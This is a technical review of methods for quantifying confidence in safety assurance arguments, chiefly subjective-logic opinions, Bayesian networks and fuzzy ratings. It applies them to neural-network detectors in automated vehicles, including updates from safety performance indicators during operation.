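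*Representation of Confidence in Assurance Cases Using the Beta Distribution* (Duan, Rayadurgam and colleagues, 2016) describes an early scheme using subjective logic. It counts the doubts, or defeaters, that reviewers have eliminated and those that remain, and uses the two counts as the parameters *α* and *β* of a Beta distribution. The paper's example is an X-ray scanner that must not give too much radiation. Reviewers have eliminated 11 of 13 doubts about the claim that the software works, but only 5 of 17 about the claim that a safety timer works.

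Adding the counts gives 16 of 30 for the whole argument, or Beta(16, 14), with a mean of 0.53, which hides the weak timer. If the top claim needs both the software and the timer, its probability cannot exceed the timer's 0.29, and multiplying the two means gives 0.25. Duan and colleagues recognise that addition is inadequate and propose weights and a logical restructuring of the argument instead. According to fortiss' *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases*, the modelling tool AutoFOCUS implements their approach and displays a pair of counts, such as 15/29, on each goal.

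The mapping also has no prior, so a reviewer who thinks of a single doubt and eliminates it gets *β* = 0, which Duan and colleagues interpret as full confidence. The usual opinion formula with *W* = 2 gives an uncertainty of 0.67 after one success. Neither formula can correct for a reviewer who lists ten trivial doubts and eliminates them all.

Chunchun Yuan and colleagues (2017) extended this line of work with separate templates for single, conjunctive, disjunctive and alternative arguments. These templates already used deduction, multiplication and fusion, but in a different order. As Herd and colleagues point out, Yuan and colleagues assumed in the disjunctive and alternative templates that breaking a claim into subclaims adds no uncertainty. The newer semantics places a warrant after the subgoals have been combined, so developers can express doubt about whether they have left out a subgoal.

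*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) labels each claim true, false or uncertain instead of giving it a fraction. If the justification for a step is true, the conclusion takes the value of its subclaims. Otherwise it is uncertain. In the paper's example, a program looks for cracks in photographs and performs as well as experts on the same photographs. The top claim compares the program with experts who inspect the structure itself, and they might find more cracks up close. That doubt makes the top claim uncertain, however good the test results are.

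This rule treats warrants of 0.95 and 0.5 the same unless an assessor is willing to call the first one true. It does not measure progress while an argument is incomplete, but it also cannot combine several weak justifications into a high figure. The choice of operator does not settle whether such figures should be trusted at all.

### Evidence that shares a data set or a model

The operators' main technical weakness is that cumulative fusion, multiplication and co-multiplication all assume independence. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that real arguments often violate this assumption, for example when several metrics come from the same data set or model, as recall and the Brier score did in the traffic-sign study.

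Fusion is the simplest case, as with the two teams that tested the same ten signs. In general, cumulative fusion of an opinion with an exact copy of itself changes its uncertainty from *u* to

*u* ÷ (2 − *u*)

When *u* is small, this is almost exactly half. The table shows the result of fusing two branches of a safety case as independent evidence when both cite the same 470 hits and 10 misses.

| Treatment | Apparent hits and misses | *u* | 95% interval for recall starts at |
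|---|---|---|---|
| Counted once | 470, 10 | 0.0042 | 0.962 |
| Fused with itself | 940, 20 | 0.0021 | 0.968 |

Nobody has tested another picture, yet an argument that requires a lower bound of 0.965 would now pass.

The error also affects goals higher in the argument. In the worked argument, G5 had no evidence. If the developers filled the gap by citing the evidence for G4 again, cumulative fusion would reduce the uncertainty from 0.14 to 0.08 before the next warrant, and belief in the top goal would rise from 0.74 to 0.77. Averaging fusion would correctly leave that belief at 0.74, but developers have to notice the overlap to know that they should use it.

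Multiplication and co-multiplication involve another kind of dependence. Herd and colleagues call two opinions independent if their sources of evidence do not overlap. Separate evidence is not enough to justify the formulas, because two measures can fail for the same reason even if separate teams tested them on separate data.

Suppose a car has two networks that can each detect road works, both trained on the same labels. The labels are sound with probability 0.9. If they are sound, each network works with probability 0.95, independently of the other. If the labels are wrong, neither network works. Each network therefore works with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The table uses ordinary probabilities to compare the correct results with those obtained by treating the networks as independent.

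| Claim | Treated as independent | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| At least one network works | 0.979 | 0.898 |
| Both networks work | 0.731 | 0.812 |

When the car needs only one of the two networks to work, assuming independence gives a failure probability of 2% instead of the true 10%. When the car needs both, assuming independence overestimates the failure probability, because networks that fail together also succeed together. Developers should therefore worry most about shared data where the argument relies on redundancy, such as a backup system or a second item of evidence for the same claim.

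The conditional goals that Herd and colleagues use for assumptions partly solve this problem. Developers can write "the labels are sound" as an explicit assumption, combine the two branches on the condition that it holds, and remove the condition once, above the point where the branches meet. In the example this gives the correct value of 0.9 × (1 − 0.05²), or 0.898, while removing the condition separately in each branch gives a misleading 0.979. Herd and colleagues leave a systematic treatment of shared sources to future work.

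This remedy works only for common causes that someone has identified. Developers could look for these by recording which data set, labelling team, model and simulator each item of evidence depends on, and checking for entries that appear in more than one branch. The record would show that two networks learned from the same labels, but not that two separately collected data sets both lack road works at night.

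## Whether confidence figures for safety arguments can be trusted

The worked argument ended with a belief of 0.74 in its top goal. An assessor deciding whether to release a car needs to know whether arguments with a belief of 0.74 are right more often than arguments with a belief of 0.6. The formulas alone cannot settle this, because the answer depends on how well people choose the inputs and on how the formulas treat an argument with a serious flaw.

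### Twelve proposals and their counterexamples

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a study for NASA, examined 12 proposals. Five used Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of events linked by conditional probabilities. Six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related methods, including Jøsang's opinions, and one used a weighted average.

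Many of the papers supported their method with a worked example that gave a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway reproduced these examples where they could, changed the evidence, and checked whether the result was still plausible. They kept the original weights and rules so that nobody could blame a bad result on misuse of the method. They found implausible results for nine of the 12 papers. Two others had no example they could reproduce, and the example in the last paper was unsuitable for variation.

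The method of Ayoub and colleagues rates how sufficient the evidence is for each hazard and averages the ratings. In a counterexample, Graydon and Holloway imagined a system with 21 hazards, good evidence for each, and an overall sufficiency of 0.801. They then supposed that someone had entered the wrong premises into the program that checked the proof for one hazard, which made the proof worthless. That hazard's rating fell from 0.8 to 0.05, but the overall score fell only to 0.765. In another variant, operating records showed a different hazard occurring far more often than the limit allowed, and the overall score was 0.777. Both flawed arguments pass the method's informal test, which is that uncertainty must not be very high compared with sufficiency.

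Graydon and Holloway also merged 19 of the hazards into one without changing the evidence, and report that the score fell from 0.765 to 0.079. The second figure seems to be a mistake. The merger leaves three hazards, rated 0.8, 0.05 and 0.815, which average 0.555. Dividing the sum of these ratings by 21 instead of three gives 0.079. The score still depends on how analysts group the hazards, but the effect is much smaller than reported, and the merged argument would also pass the test.

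Another counterexample, which uses opinions, comes from an earlier paper by Duan and colleagues about the airport X-ray scanner. Graydon and Holloway supposed that a proof gave 95% belief that the software was correct, while a failed test gave 95% disbelief. Cumulative fusion turned these into a belief and a disbelief of 0.49 each, but the belief in the top claim, that all causes of excess radiation had been eliminated, was still 0.90. Adding a weak code inspection that found nothing wrong raised it to 0.91. The test may have exposed a fault that neither a proof nor an inspection of the source code could find, such as a wrong compiler setting, so engineers should investigate the failure before anyone relies on the 0.90.

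Most of that 0.90 comes from a poor choice of operator. The original example joined the software and the safety timer with "or", although the top claim needs both. Multiplication gives a belief of 0.41 and a disbelief of 0.56, so an analyst who used the 2026 semantics correctly would get a clear warning at the top claim. But the proof would still cancel out half of the failed test during fusion, unless the analyst entered the failure as a defeater.

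A third method rates a list of hazards partly on whether different people wrote and checked it and whether there is information about their competence. A list could get the highest rating even if that information shows they are incompetent, because the method only requires that the information exist.

Graydon and Holloway conclude that there is "no plausible justification" for basing release decisions on confidence figures without strong and direct evidence that the figures are trustworthy. They do not claim that the underlying theories are wrong. They add that a number may be riskier than a verbal judgement of the same quality, because readers tend to trust its apparent precision.

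### The reply from Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, answered this criticism in December 2025. Most of the work in their approach comes before any calculation. Each step of the argument should be deductive, meaning that the subclaims guarantee the claim above them. An argument that covers a list of hazards one by one is deductive only if a further claim states that the list is complete, and that claim needs its own evidence.

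Evidence must also discriminate between a claim and its opposite. One measure of this compares the probability of seeing evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true with the probability of seeing it if *c* is false:

(*P*(*e*|*c*) − *P*(*e*|not *c*)) ÷ (*P*(*e*|*c*) + *P*(*e*|not *c*))

Suppose that 95% of the networks that are good enough for the highway pilot would pass a certain test, but so would 90% of those that are not. The measure is then only 0.03. If only 10% of the inadequate networks would pass, the measure is 0.81. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against calculating such numbers and consider ratings of low, medium and high sufficient.

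Reviewers then search for defeaters and resolve them or accept them as negligible. Only an argument that passes this review receives a probability. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives this order as its main answer to the 21 hazards. Reviewers would not accept the claim with the worthless proof as true, so the assessment would stop until someone repaired the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby reject Dempster-Shafer theory and opinions for the interior of an argument because these methods are meant to assess its logic, its resistance to objections and its strength all at once.

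The order matters because, as they acknowledge, one weak subclaim among many hardly changes the result of their formulas. They used to multiply the confidence in the subclaims or add up the doubts, but stopped using either as a general rule because the top claim always ended up with very low confidence. Their new rule depends on why an argument has several subclaims. For example, if each covers a separate part of the problem, they take a weighted average.

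The table applies four rules to a claim with 20 equally weighted subclaims. "Sum of doubts" subtracts every subclaim's doubt from 1, with a minimum result of zero.

| Confidence in the subclaims | Average | Product | Sum of doubts | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 19 at 0.95, one at 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 19 at 0.95, one at 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.05 |

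If the claim is that all 20 hazards are under control, its probability must lie between the values in the last two columns, and it equals the product if the subclaims are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby define confidence as the probability that the claim is true, but the average cannot be that probability, because it lies above this range in the second and third rows. The average makes more sense as the share of concerns that the evidence has dealt with.

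A logical review would surely reject the argument in the third row, but the weakness in the second is harder to catch. Reviewers might well accept a subclaim that they consider 70% likely, and readers would not see that doubt from the average of 0.94. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the calculation to draw attention to such subclaims, but this happens only if people read the figure for each subclaim as well as the one for the top-level claim.

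Multiplying confidence figures can give too low a result when an argument has many parts. Graydon and Holloway applied Cyra and Górski's method to an argument with 20 hazards. Four were certainly under control, and confidence that the others were under control was very high for 13 and high for three. The method returned very low confidence in the system's safety. A threshold strict enough to reject a system with an uncontrolled hazard would also reject this one. Multiplying opinions has the same effect, because 20 independent subgoals, each with a projected probability of 0.95, have a combined projected probability of only 0.36.

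Bloomfield and Rushby suggest one use for a confidence figure that shows how much depends on it. If *P* is the probability that the argument is correct, then

overall risk = *P* × (risk if it is correct) + (1 − *P*) × (risk if it is not)

Suppose a network fails once in 10,000 trials if its safety argument is correct and once in 100 if it is not. If the probability *P* that the argument is correct is 0.95, the overall failure rate is about six in 10,000, six times the rate in the argument. Most of that comes from multiplying the 5% doubt by the guessed failure rate if the argument is wrong, and those two numbers have the least evidence behind them.

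### Belief networks, fuzzy terms and qualitative review

For subclaims with complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian belief network. In such a network, the two road-works detectors trained on the same labels could each have an arrow from a single event, "the labels are sound". A person has to build the network because the diagram of a safety argument does not show such dependencies. The network also needs many probabilities. An event that depends on four others, each true or false, needs 16 probabilities unless the analyst assumes a simpler formula.

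A ready-made network can produce badly wrong confidence figures. In one that Graydon and Holloway tested, cutting the confidence that the hazard list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered the confidence in safety only from 90% to 86%. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that this is implausible and blame the use of one pattern for every argument. Their own rule multiplies by the confidence that the list is complete, so the confidence in safety would fall below 0.1%.

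In *Certus*, a language designed by Diemert and Weber, users enter words such as "high" or "very low" instead of numbers. Each word stands for a *fuzzy set*, a range with blurred edges. In the paper's illustration, confidence from 0.6 to 0.8 is definitely high, while values between 0.5 and 0.6 or between 0.8 and 0.9 are high only to some degree. Diemert and Weber prefer words because nobody can say why a confidence of 0.93 should be acceptable and 0.92 not, and because non-experts may take 0.93 to mean that the system has a 7% chance of failing.

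Users also write the rules for combining confidence, and other people can read them. In an example about adaptive cruise control, one rule caps confidence in a claim about software at "high", however good the source code inspection, because inspection alone cannot justify more.

Strong parts of a safety argument can hide a weak one even when confidence is expressed in words instead of numbers. The 2025 version of Certus had a built-in rule that converted the words to whole numbers, averaged them and rounded down. With 20 hazards at "very high" and one at "zero", it would return "high". Taking the lowest value would return "zero", so the choice of rule matters as much as it does with numbers.

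Reviewers can also assess confidence without any calculation. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety cases. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the interviews revealed scepticism that a nuanced judgement could be "reduced to a number" and doubts about whether the results were trustworthy. Bloomfield and Rushby also found little enthusiasm for quantitative methods in other studies of practitioners.

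Both verbal judgements and numerical estimates have contributed to failures. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, in which people understood "fair chance" differently. They also cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about seals in cold weather. These cases suggest recording the reasons along with any figure, and never using the figure to overrule an unanswered objection.

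### The effort of producing a figure

The practitioners also named additional work as a main barrier. Diemert and Weber (2026) estimated this work by counting decisions in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*. They modelled an argument with 226 claims and 132 items of evidence, roughly the average size of six published safety cases. Their worst case assumes that users set every parameter themselves, while their average case assumes that users do so for one step in five and otherwise rely on defaults.

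| Method | Decisions, worst case | Decisions, average case | Hours, average case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |
| Bayesian belief network | 971 | 480 | 14 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |

Diemert and Weber put the worst case for Certus at 270 hours, but their formula gives about 94. This worst case assumes that users write a separate rule for every combination of the nine confidence levels, which the language lets them avoid.

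The estimated hours depend mainly on the assumption that each judgement about evidence takes five minutes. Diemert and Weber chose this value by intuition, as they did the 30 seconds they allow for every other decision. Judging the evidence accounts for 11 of the 13 hours estimated for Certus. The estimate for the Dempster-Shafer method is twice as long mainly because the model counts two five-minute judgements for each item of evidence, one for the decision and one for the confidence in it. If five minutes covered both, the total would be about 15 hours. The paper discloses that Diemert works for a company that sells software for safety cases, and an independent timing study would be more convincing.

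They did not include subjective logic, but the same way of counting gives a rough figure for it. In the semantics of Herd and colleagues, each claim above the evidence needs an operator and two conditional opinions with two free numbers each, and each item of evidence needs two numbers. That makes about 1,400 decisions in the worst case, excluding base rates. For a neural network, the time each decision takes is probably a bigger problem than the number of decisions, because five minutes is far too short to judge whether a recall figure applies to the road.

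### What would validate a figure

Graydon and Holloway propose three tests of a confidence method. Different assessors should reach similar results for the same argument. Different but acceptable arguments for the same system should also score similarly. Systems with high scores should later have fewer accidents. Agreement alone would prove little, since a method that always returned "medium" would pass the first two tests.

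A review of 12 proposals for quantifying confidence in safety arguments found only two empirical checks. In one, Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to rate the conclusions of short arguments. When students rated the same conclusion twice, their ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 of a category, depending on the kind of argument. Their ratings differed from the method's results by 0.7 to 1.1 categories. The confidence scale has six levels, so one category is a fifth of its range. Assessors who vary this much cannot justify a belief stated to two decimal places. Cyra and Górski also used the students' answers to set the method's parameters, so the method probably fits those answers better than it would fit ratings of new arguments.

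Nair and colleagues also checked their method by presenting it to 21 safety experts. Thirteen agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, and eight were neutral. Graydon and Holloway point out that the experts had no data on accuracy and that people who answer surveys often try to please the researchers.

Opinions have difficulty with the test that compares different arguments for the same system. Each warrant lowers belief, so an argument with more steps tends to end with less belief. Herd and colleagues' semantics would pass the test only if developers reliably assigned stronger warrants to smaller steps.

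None of the proposals that Graydon and Holloway reviewed included a test of its confidence figures against later accidents. Such a test would be difficult because accidents are rare and most safety arguments are confidential. It would also need about 150 arguments rated 0.95, whose top claims had later proved true or false, to tell whether such arguments are right 95% of the time or only 90%. That number gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

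Neural networks are an easier place to start because researchers can check many of the smaller claims. For example, before a detector is released in a new city, they could collect opinions about its recall there, each stated as an interval. Afterwards, they could label a large sample of images from that city and count how many of the intervals contain the measured recall. This would test the opinions about recall, but not the warrants and operators that connect recall to the safety of the car.

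Researchers could also test whether a confidence figure makes reviewers miss flaws. They could give reviewers safety arguments with known errors, such as a test set that duplicates training images, and show a confidence figure to only half of the reviewers. If that half found fewer errors, the figure would be harmful even if its value were reasonable. Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples also contain deliberate flaws, but they were worked out on paper, without reviewers. Diemert tested whether the built-in rules of Certus respond when confidence in a subclaim changes or someone adds a defeater. This is a useful check on the rules, but it does not show whether people would notice a flaw and enter it.

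### Standards and language models

Current standards for automated vehicles call for an argument but leave the choice of confidence method largely open. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case. ISO 21448 calls for developers to show that the remaining risk from a system's functional limits is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, is a publicly available specification, a document with less formal standing than a full international standard. Certus describes the safety case as central to the ISO/PAS 8800 assurance process.

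None of the three seems to require a confidence figure for the whole argument, or to specify a method that an assessor must accept. Developers who submit such a figure would therefore have to justify the method as well. A confidence interval for a test result is easier to defend because it covers only sampling error.

Bloomfield and Rushby see a more modest role for confidence figures in standards that grade functions by risk, such as ISO 26262 for cars. These standards allow less evidence for lower grades, and a confidence figure could help developers decide where to reduce it. The figure would only have to rank versions of the same argument correctly, which is easier than giving an accurate probability.

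No published safety case for a large language model seems to use subjective-logic opinions. The 2025 work on confidence in frontier AI safety cases does not use them to handle defeaters. Anyone applying them to a language model would first have to decide what counts as an independent trial, since thousands of prompts written from the same template may succeed or fail together, like consecutive frames from one camera.

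## Updating an opinion during operation

Once cars are on the road, every drive produces evidence about the claims in their safety case. Developers can use this evidence to update their opinions, but they first have to decide what to measure and how much weight to give each result.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, the standard for autonomous products, introduced the *safety performance indicator* for autonomous vehicles. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case and monitored over time. Crossing the threshold is a violation and counts as evidence against the claim.

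*Lagging* indicators record what has already gone wrong, such as accidents, system failures or interventions by a human driver. *Leading* indicators, such as the number of low-confidence classifications, give earlier warning and supply data within minutes, but developers need separate evidence that they predict accidents. Lagging indicators measure more directly what the safety case is about, but accidents are rare and so provide little data.

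Developers can choose indicators by asking what could prove each claim in the argument wrong during operation. Herd and Heinemann credit this method to Richard Hawkins and Philippa Ryan Conmy. Daniel Ratiu and colleagues add indicators that check the other indicators, because a lack of reported violations could mean that a monitor is broken.

Opinions allow support for a claim to rise or fall by small amounts during operation. In an argument without numbers, a violation either refutes a claim or leaves it unchanged, and years of good performance have no effect until reviewers next meet.

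### A worked example with traffic cones

Herd and Heinemann apply this to a function that detects road works by their traffic cones. In tests before release, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.7%. With a prior weight of 2, the opinion on the claim about the detector's performance is (0.9558, 0.0434, 0.0008).

During operation, a monitor checks each camera frame and records a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. After every ten frames, it forms an opinion on the indicator from the numbers of frames without and with a violation. The update then has two steps:

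1. Cumulative fusion adds the ten frames to the counts behind the claim.
2. The refuting challenger, which Herd and colleagues introduced for defeaters, moves belief in the claim to disbelief if the window contained violations.

Herd and Heinemann describe the second step in words: the amount moved is proportional to the disbelief in the indicator, and the uncertainty stays the same. The simplest formula that fits this description, inferred here from their wording, is

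new *b* = *b* × (1 − *d* of the indicator)

new *d* = *d* + *b* × (*d* of the indicator)

All the results below for this rule are new calculations from that formula.

A window with no violations gives the indicator the opinion (10 ÷ 12, 0, 2 ÷ 12). Its disbelief is zero, so only fusion has an effect. A window with one violation gives (9 ÷ 12, 1 ÷ 12, 2 ÷ 12), and the second step moves a twelfth of the belief in the claim to disbelief.

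| Opinion on the claim | *b* | *d* | *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 0.9558 | 0.0434 | 0.0008 |
| After a clean window | 0.9560 | 0.0432 | 0.0008 |
| After one violation, fusion only | 0.9555 | 0.0436 | 0.0008 |
| After one violation, with the penalty | 0.8759 | 0.1233 | 0.0008 |

Fusion alone is the ordinary Beta update, and it lowers belief by 0.0002. The penalty makes the drop about 350 times as large. Restoring the lost belief then takes 443 clean windows, or a little over seven minutes at ten frames per second, compared with two windows after the ordinary update.

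These figures depend heavily on the starting uncertainty, which depends in turn on a judgement about data quality. If Herd and Heinemann's allowance for doubts about the data set raised *u* to 0.1 and kept the ratio of belief to disbelief, the opinion would be equivalent to 18 observations instead of 2,440. One violation would then lower belief from 0.86 to 0.80, and two clean windows would restore it, so the car would recover in two seconds instead of seven minutes.

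### The simulated drives

Herd and Heinemann ran the method in the driving simulator CARLA, using the object detector YOLOv8. In one scene the detector missed several cones, probably because they were partly hidden. Belief in the claim fell and then recovered slowly. By the end of the drive, the opinion had less belief and less uncertainty than at the start.

The same pattern appeared in a second drive with violations. In a drive without any, belief rose steadily. A short drive at night left considerable uncertainty because it produced few frames. These drives illustrate how the rule behaves but do not test whether the resulting belief predicts anything, such as the detector's recall on later drives.

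The simulator also supplied the true position of every cone, which a car on the road doesn't have. Salako and Muhammad describe two ways to find the right answer afterwards. If the software's decision did not affect what happened next, later recordings can show whether it was correct. For example, a cone that the detector missed at 60 metres may be obvious at 20. If the car braked, however, a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary, and analysts have to simulate what would have happened without it. Both methods take time, so a penalty applied within seconds has to rely on a substitute for the truth, such as disagreement between the camera and another sensor.

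Herd and Heinemann set the threshold and the window length by hand, and acknowledge that real applications may need extensive tuning. Their assumption that successive windows are independent can also fail. A lorry that hides most of the cones for three seconds would probably cause violations in all 30 frames. The penalty would be applied to three windows as if their failures were independent, reducing belief from 0.956 to 0.004. Recovery would take about an hour and a half of driving without violations.

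### How the penalty distorts the opinion

The update adds a count of frames to a count of cones. Before release, each success was a cone that the detector found, but in operation a success is a frame in which it missed fewer than half of the cones. A detector that found only 60% of the cones in every frame would never violate the threshold, so belief in its performance would keep rising.

A frame with no cones also counts as a success. At ten frames per second, an hour on a motorway without road works would raise belief from 0.956 to 0.997, even though there were no cones to detect. The monitor could avoid this by skipping empty frames.

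When there are few cones, violations are common even if the detector is as good as the tests showed. If only one cone is within range, missing it is a violation, and a detector with a recall of 95.7% misses it in about one frame in 23. If frames are independent, 36% of windows would contain a violation. The rule lowers belief for these misses even though the claim already allowed for them. After one minute of this, belief would fall to 0.16 on average. Adding up the counts instead would leave belief at about 0.956, since the detector has not changed.

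Rarer violations have the same effect more slowly. Each one moves a twelfth of all the belief accumulated so far to disbelief, which never expires, while the clean frames between violations add only a fixed amount of belief. With one violation per 1,000 frames, belief falls to about 0.11 after 100,000 frames and continues towards zero.

The size of the penalty also depends on how developers divide the frames into windows. The table shows the belief after the same 100 frames, of which only the last contains a violation.

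| Window length | Share of belief moved | Belief after 100 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 1/3 | 0.64 |
| 10 frames | 1/12 | 0.88 |
| 100 frames | 1/102 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary Beta update | none | 0.96 |

The opinion therefore no longer estimates recall. After the single violation in the worked example, the usual mapping gives a Beta distribution with a 95% interval from 0.86 to 0.89. This suggests that recall is almost certainly below 0.9, as if the detector had missed about 195 of the cones it actually found. Because the penalty leaves *u* unchanged, the opinion looks as well supported as before. Anyone who used it as an estimate of recall at a higher level of the safety argument would be seriously misled.

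Herd and Heinemann justify the rule by the need to respond promptly, and state that violations cannot increase belief in the claim. Under the inferred formula, this is true only if the claim already has enough evidence. If *u* starts at 0.3, with the same ratio of belief to disbelief as in the test, a window with one violation raises belief from 0.67 to 0.74, because the nine clean frames outweigh the penalty. The projected probability still falls slightly, from 0.82 to 0.80.

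The rule is easier to defend as an alarm. Herd and Heinemann suggest that a fleet operator could call in a human supervisor when disbelief exceeds a limit, or start collecting new training data when confidence declines. The system could avoid switching back and forth by reacting only to a drop that persists for a minimum period. Developers would have to measure how many real problems such an alarm catches and how often it is false, as with the uncertainty scores of single outputs.

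### Bayesian updates from operation

Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai proposed a Bayesian approach in 2024. Herd and Heinemann describe it as using counts from operation to update prior probabilities, then feeding the revised probabilities into a model of the system's safety architecture to produce a new estimate of operational risk. This estimate can show that performance is drifting from the developers' assumptions. Herd and Heinemann regard the two approaches as complementary, because Denney and Pai's estimates risk for the whole system while the other reacts quickly on a single claim.

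The output of the Bayesian approach remains a probability, so developers can compare it with observed failure rates. But a long good record can hide a sudden fault. After a million frames without a violation, ten violations in a row hardly change the estimated rate.

A Bayesian model can still react quickly if it includes the possibility of a sudden fault. Suppose that a cone detector violates its threshold in one frame in 1,000 when the camera is clean and in half of frames when it is dirty, and that the camera is dirty 1% of the time. If the frames are independent, Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities after a window of ten frames.

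| Violations in ten frames | Probability that the camera is dirty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 91% |
| 3 | 99.99% |

The model attributes one violation to chance but reacts strongly to two. It leaves its estimate of the long-term failure rate unchanged, because a dirty camera explains the violations. However, somebody has to think of the fault in advance and estimate how often it occurs. Successive frames are not independent, so a realistic model would need more violations to reach the same confidence. Even so, a system can react quickly and still use Bayesian updating.

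*CUBICS*, which Herd and colleagues published a few months after the cone study, goes back to plain counting without a penalty for violations. This makes it better for estimating performance but slower to detect a fault.

Operational evidence can also determine how quickly a fleet grows. Salako and Muhammad describe the "confidence bootstrapping" of Bishop and colleagues, in which developers release cars in stages and use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate a lower bound on the chance of operating without failure for a limited future period. Safe driving in one stage raises the bound for the next, and few cars are exposed to the risk while the evidence is weak.

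### Evidence that goes stale

Neither kind of update discounts old counts, so a test from three years ago weighs as much as one from yesterday. For indicators with infrequent updates, Herd and Heinemann suggest increasing the uncertainty as time passes without new evidence. A monitor for drift in the data could also trigger an early reassessment. They leave the exact rules to future work.

Two possible rules give very different results. One applies trust discounting to the opinion each day, with a factor such as 0.99. The other multiplies the counts by 0.99 each day and recalculates the opinion. The table shows how many observations the cone detector's opinion represents under each rule if no new evidence arrives.

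| Time without new evidence | Discounting the opinion | Discounting the counts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,440 | 2,440 |
| 1 day | 183 | 2,416 |
| 30 days | 6 | 1,805 |

Discounting the opinion removes most of the evidence on the first day, for the same reason as in the traffic-sign example. Discounting the counts is easier to interpret, because each observation loses 1% of its weight per day. Developers still have to choose the rate, preferably using data on how fast performance has drifted.

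Both rules also reduce disbelief over time. After the three seconds behind the lorry, the projected probability of the claim is about 0.005. With a base rate of 0.5, thirty days of discounting would raise it to 0.13, even if the car stood in a garage and nobody examined the fault. A safer policy is to let belief fade with time but keep disbelief until someone has investigated the violations. This resembles the strict interpretation of defeaters that Diemert describes.

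After retraining, the old counts describe a network that is no longer in use, so gradually reducing their weight would be too slow. Developers can form a new opinion by running the new network on the old test pictures, provided that none of them were used to train it. They can also run it on camera images previously recorded on the road, since a detector's answers do not change what the camera recorded. After that, they can collect new counts by running the network in *shadow mode*, in which it processes live images without controlling the car.

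Some evidence in a safety case does not depend on the version of the network. Diemert describes ENTRUST, a method by Calinescu and colleagues for systems that reconfigure themselves while running. ENTRUST divides the safety case into two branches. One contains evidence about the current configuration, and software regenerates this evidence after each change. The other covers the part of the system that makes the changes. That part stays the same, so the evidence about it from the design stage remains valid. A similar division for a neural network would separate test results from evidence about other things, such as the backup system. Herd and colleagues propose combining their confidence calculation with change-impact analysis, which traces the data sets and requirements affected by a change to the network.

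A change in conditions alone invalidates less of the evidence than a change to the network. A manufacturer with separate opinions for rain and dry weather only has to reweight them for a rainier region. If the region uses cones of an unfamiliar shape, the old counts don't cover them, so the opinion on detecting them should start at *u* = 1. Slightly raising the uncertainty of the whole opinion would understate the doubt about the new cones and discard sound evidence about the old ones.
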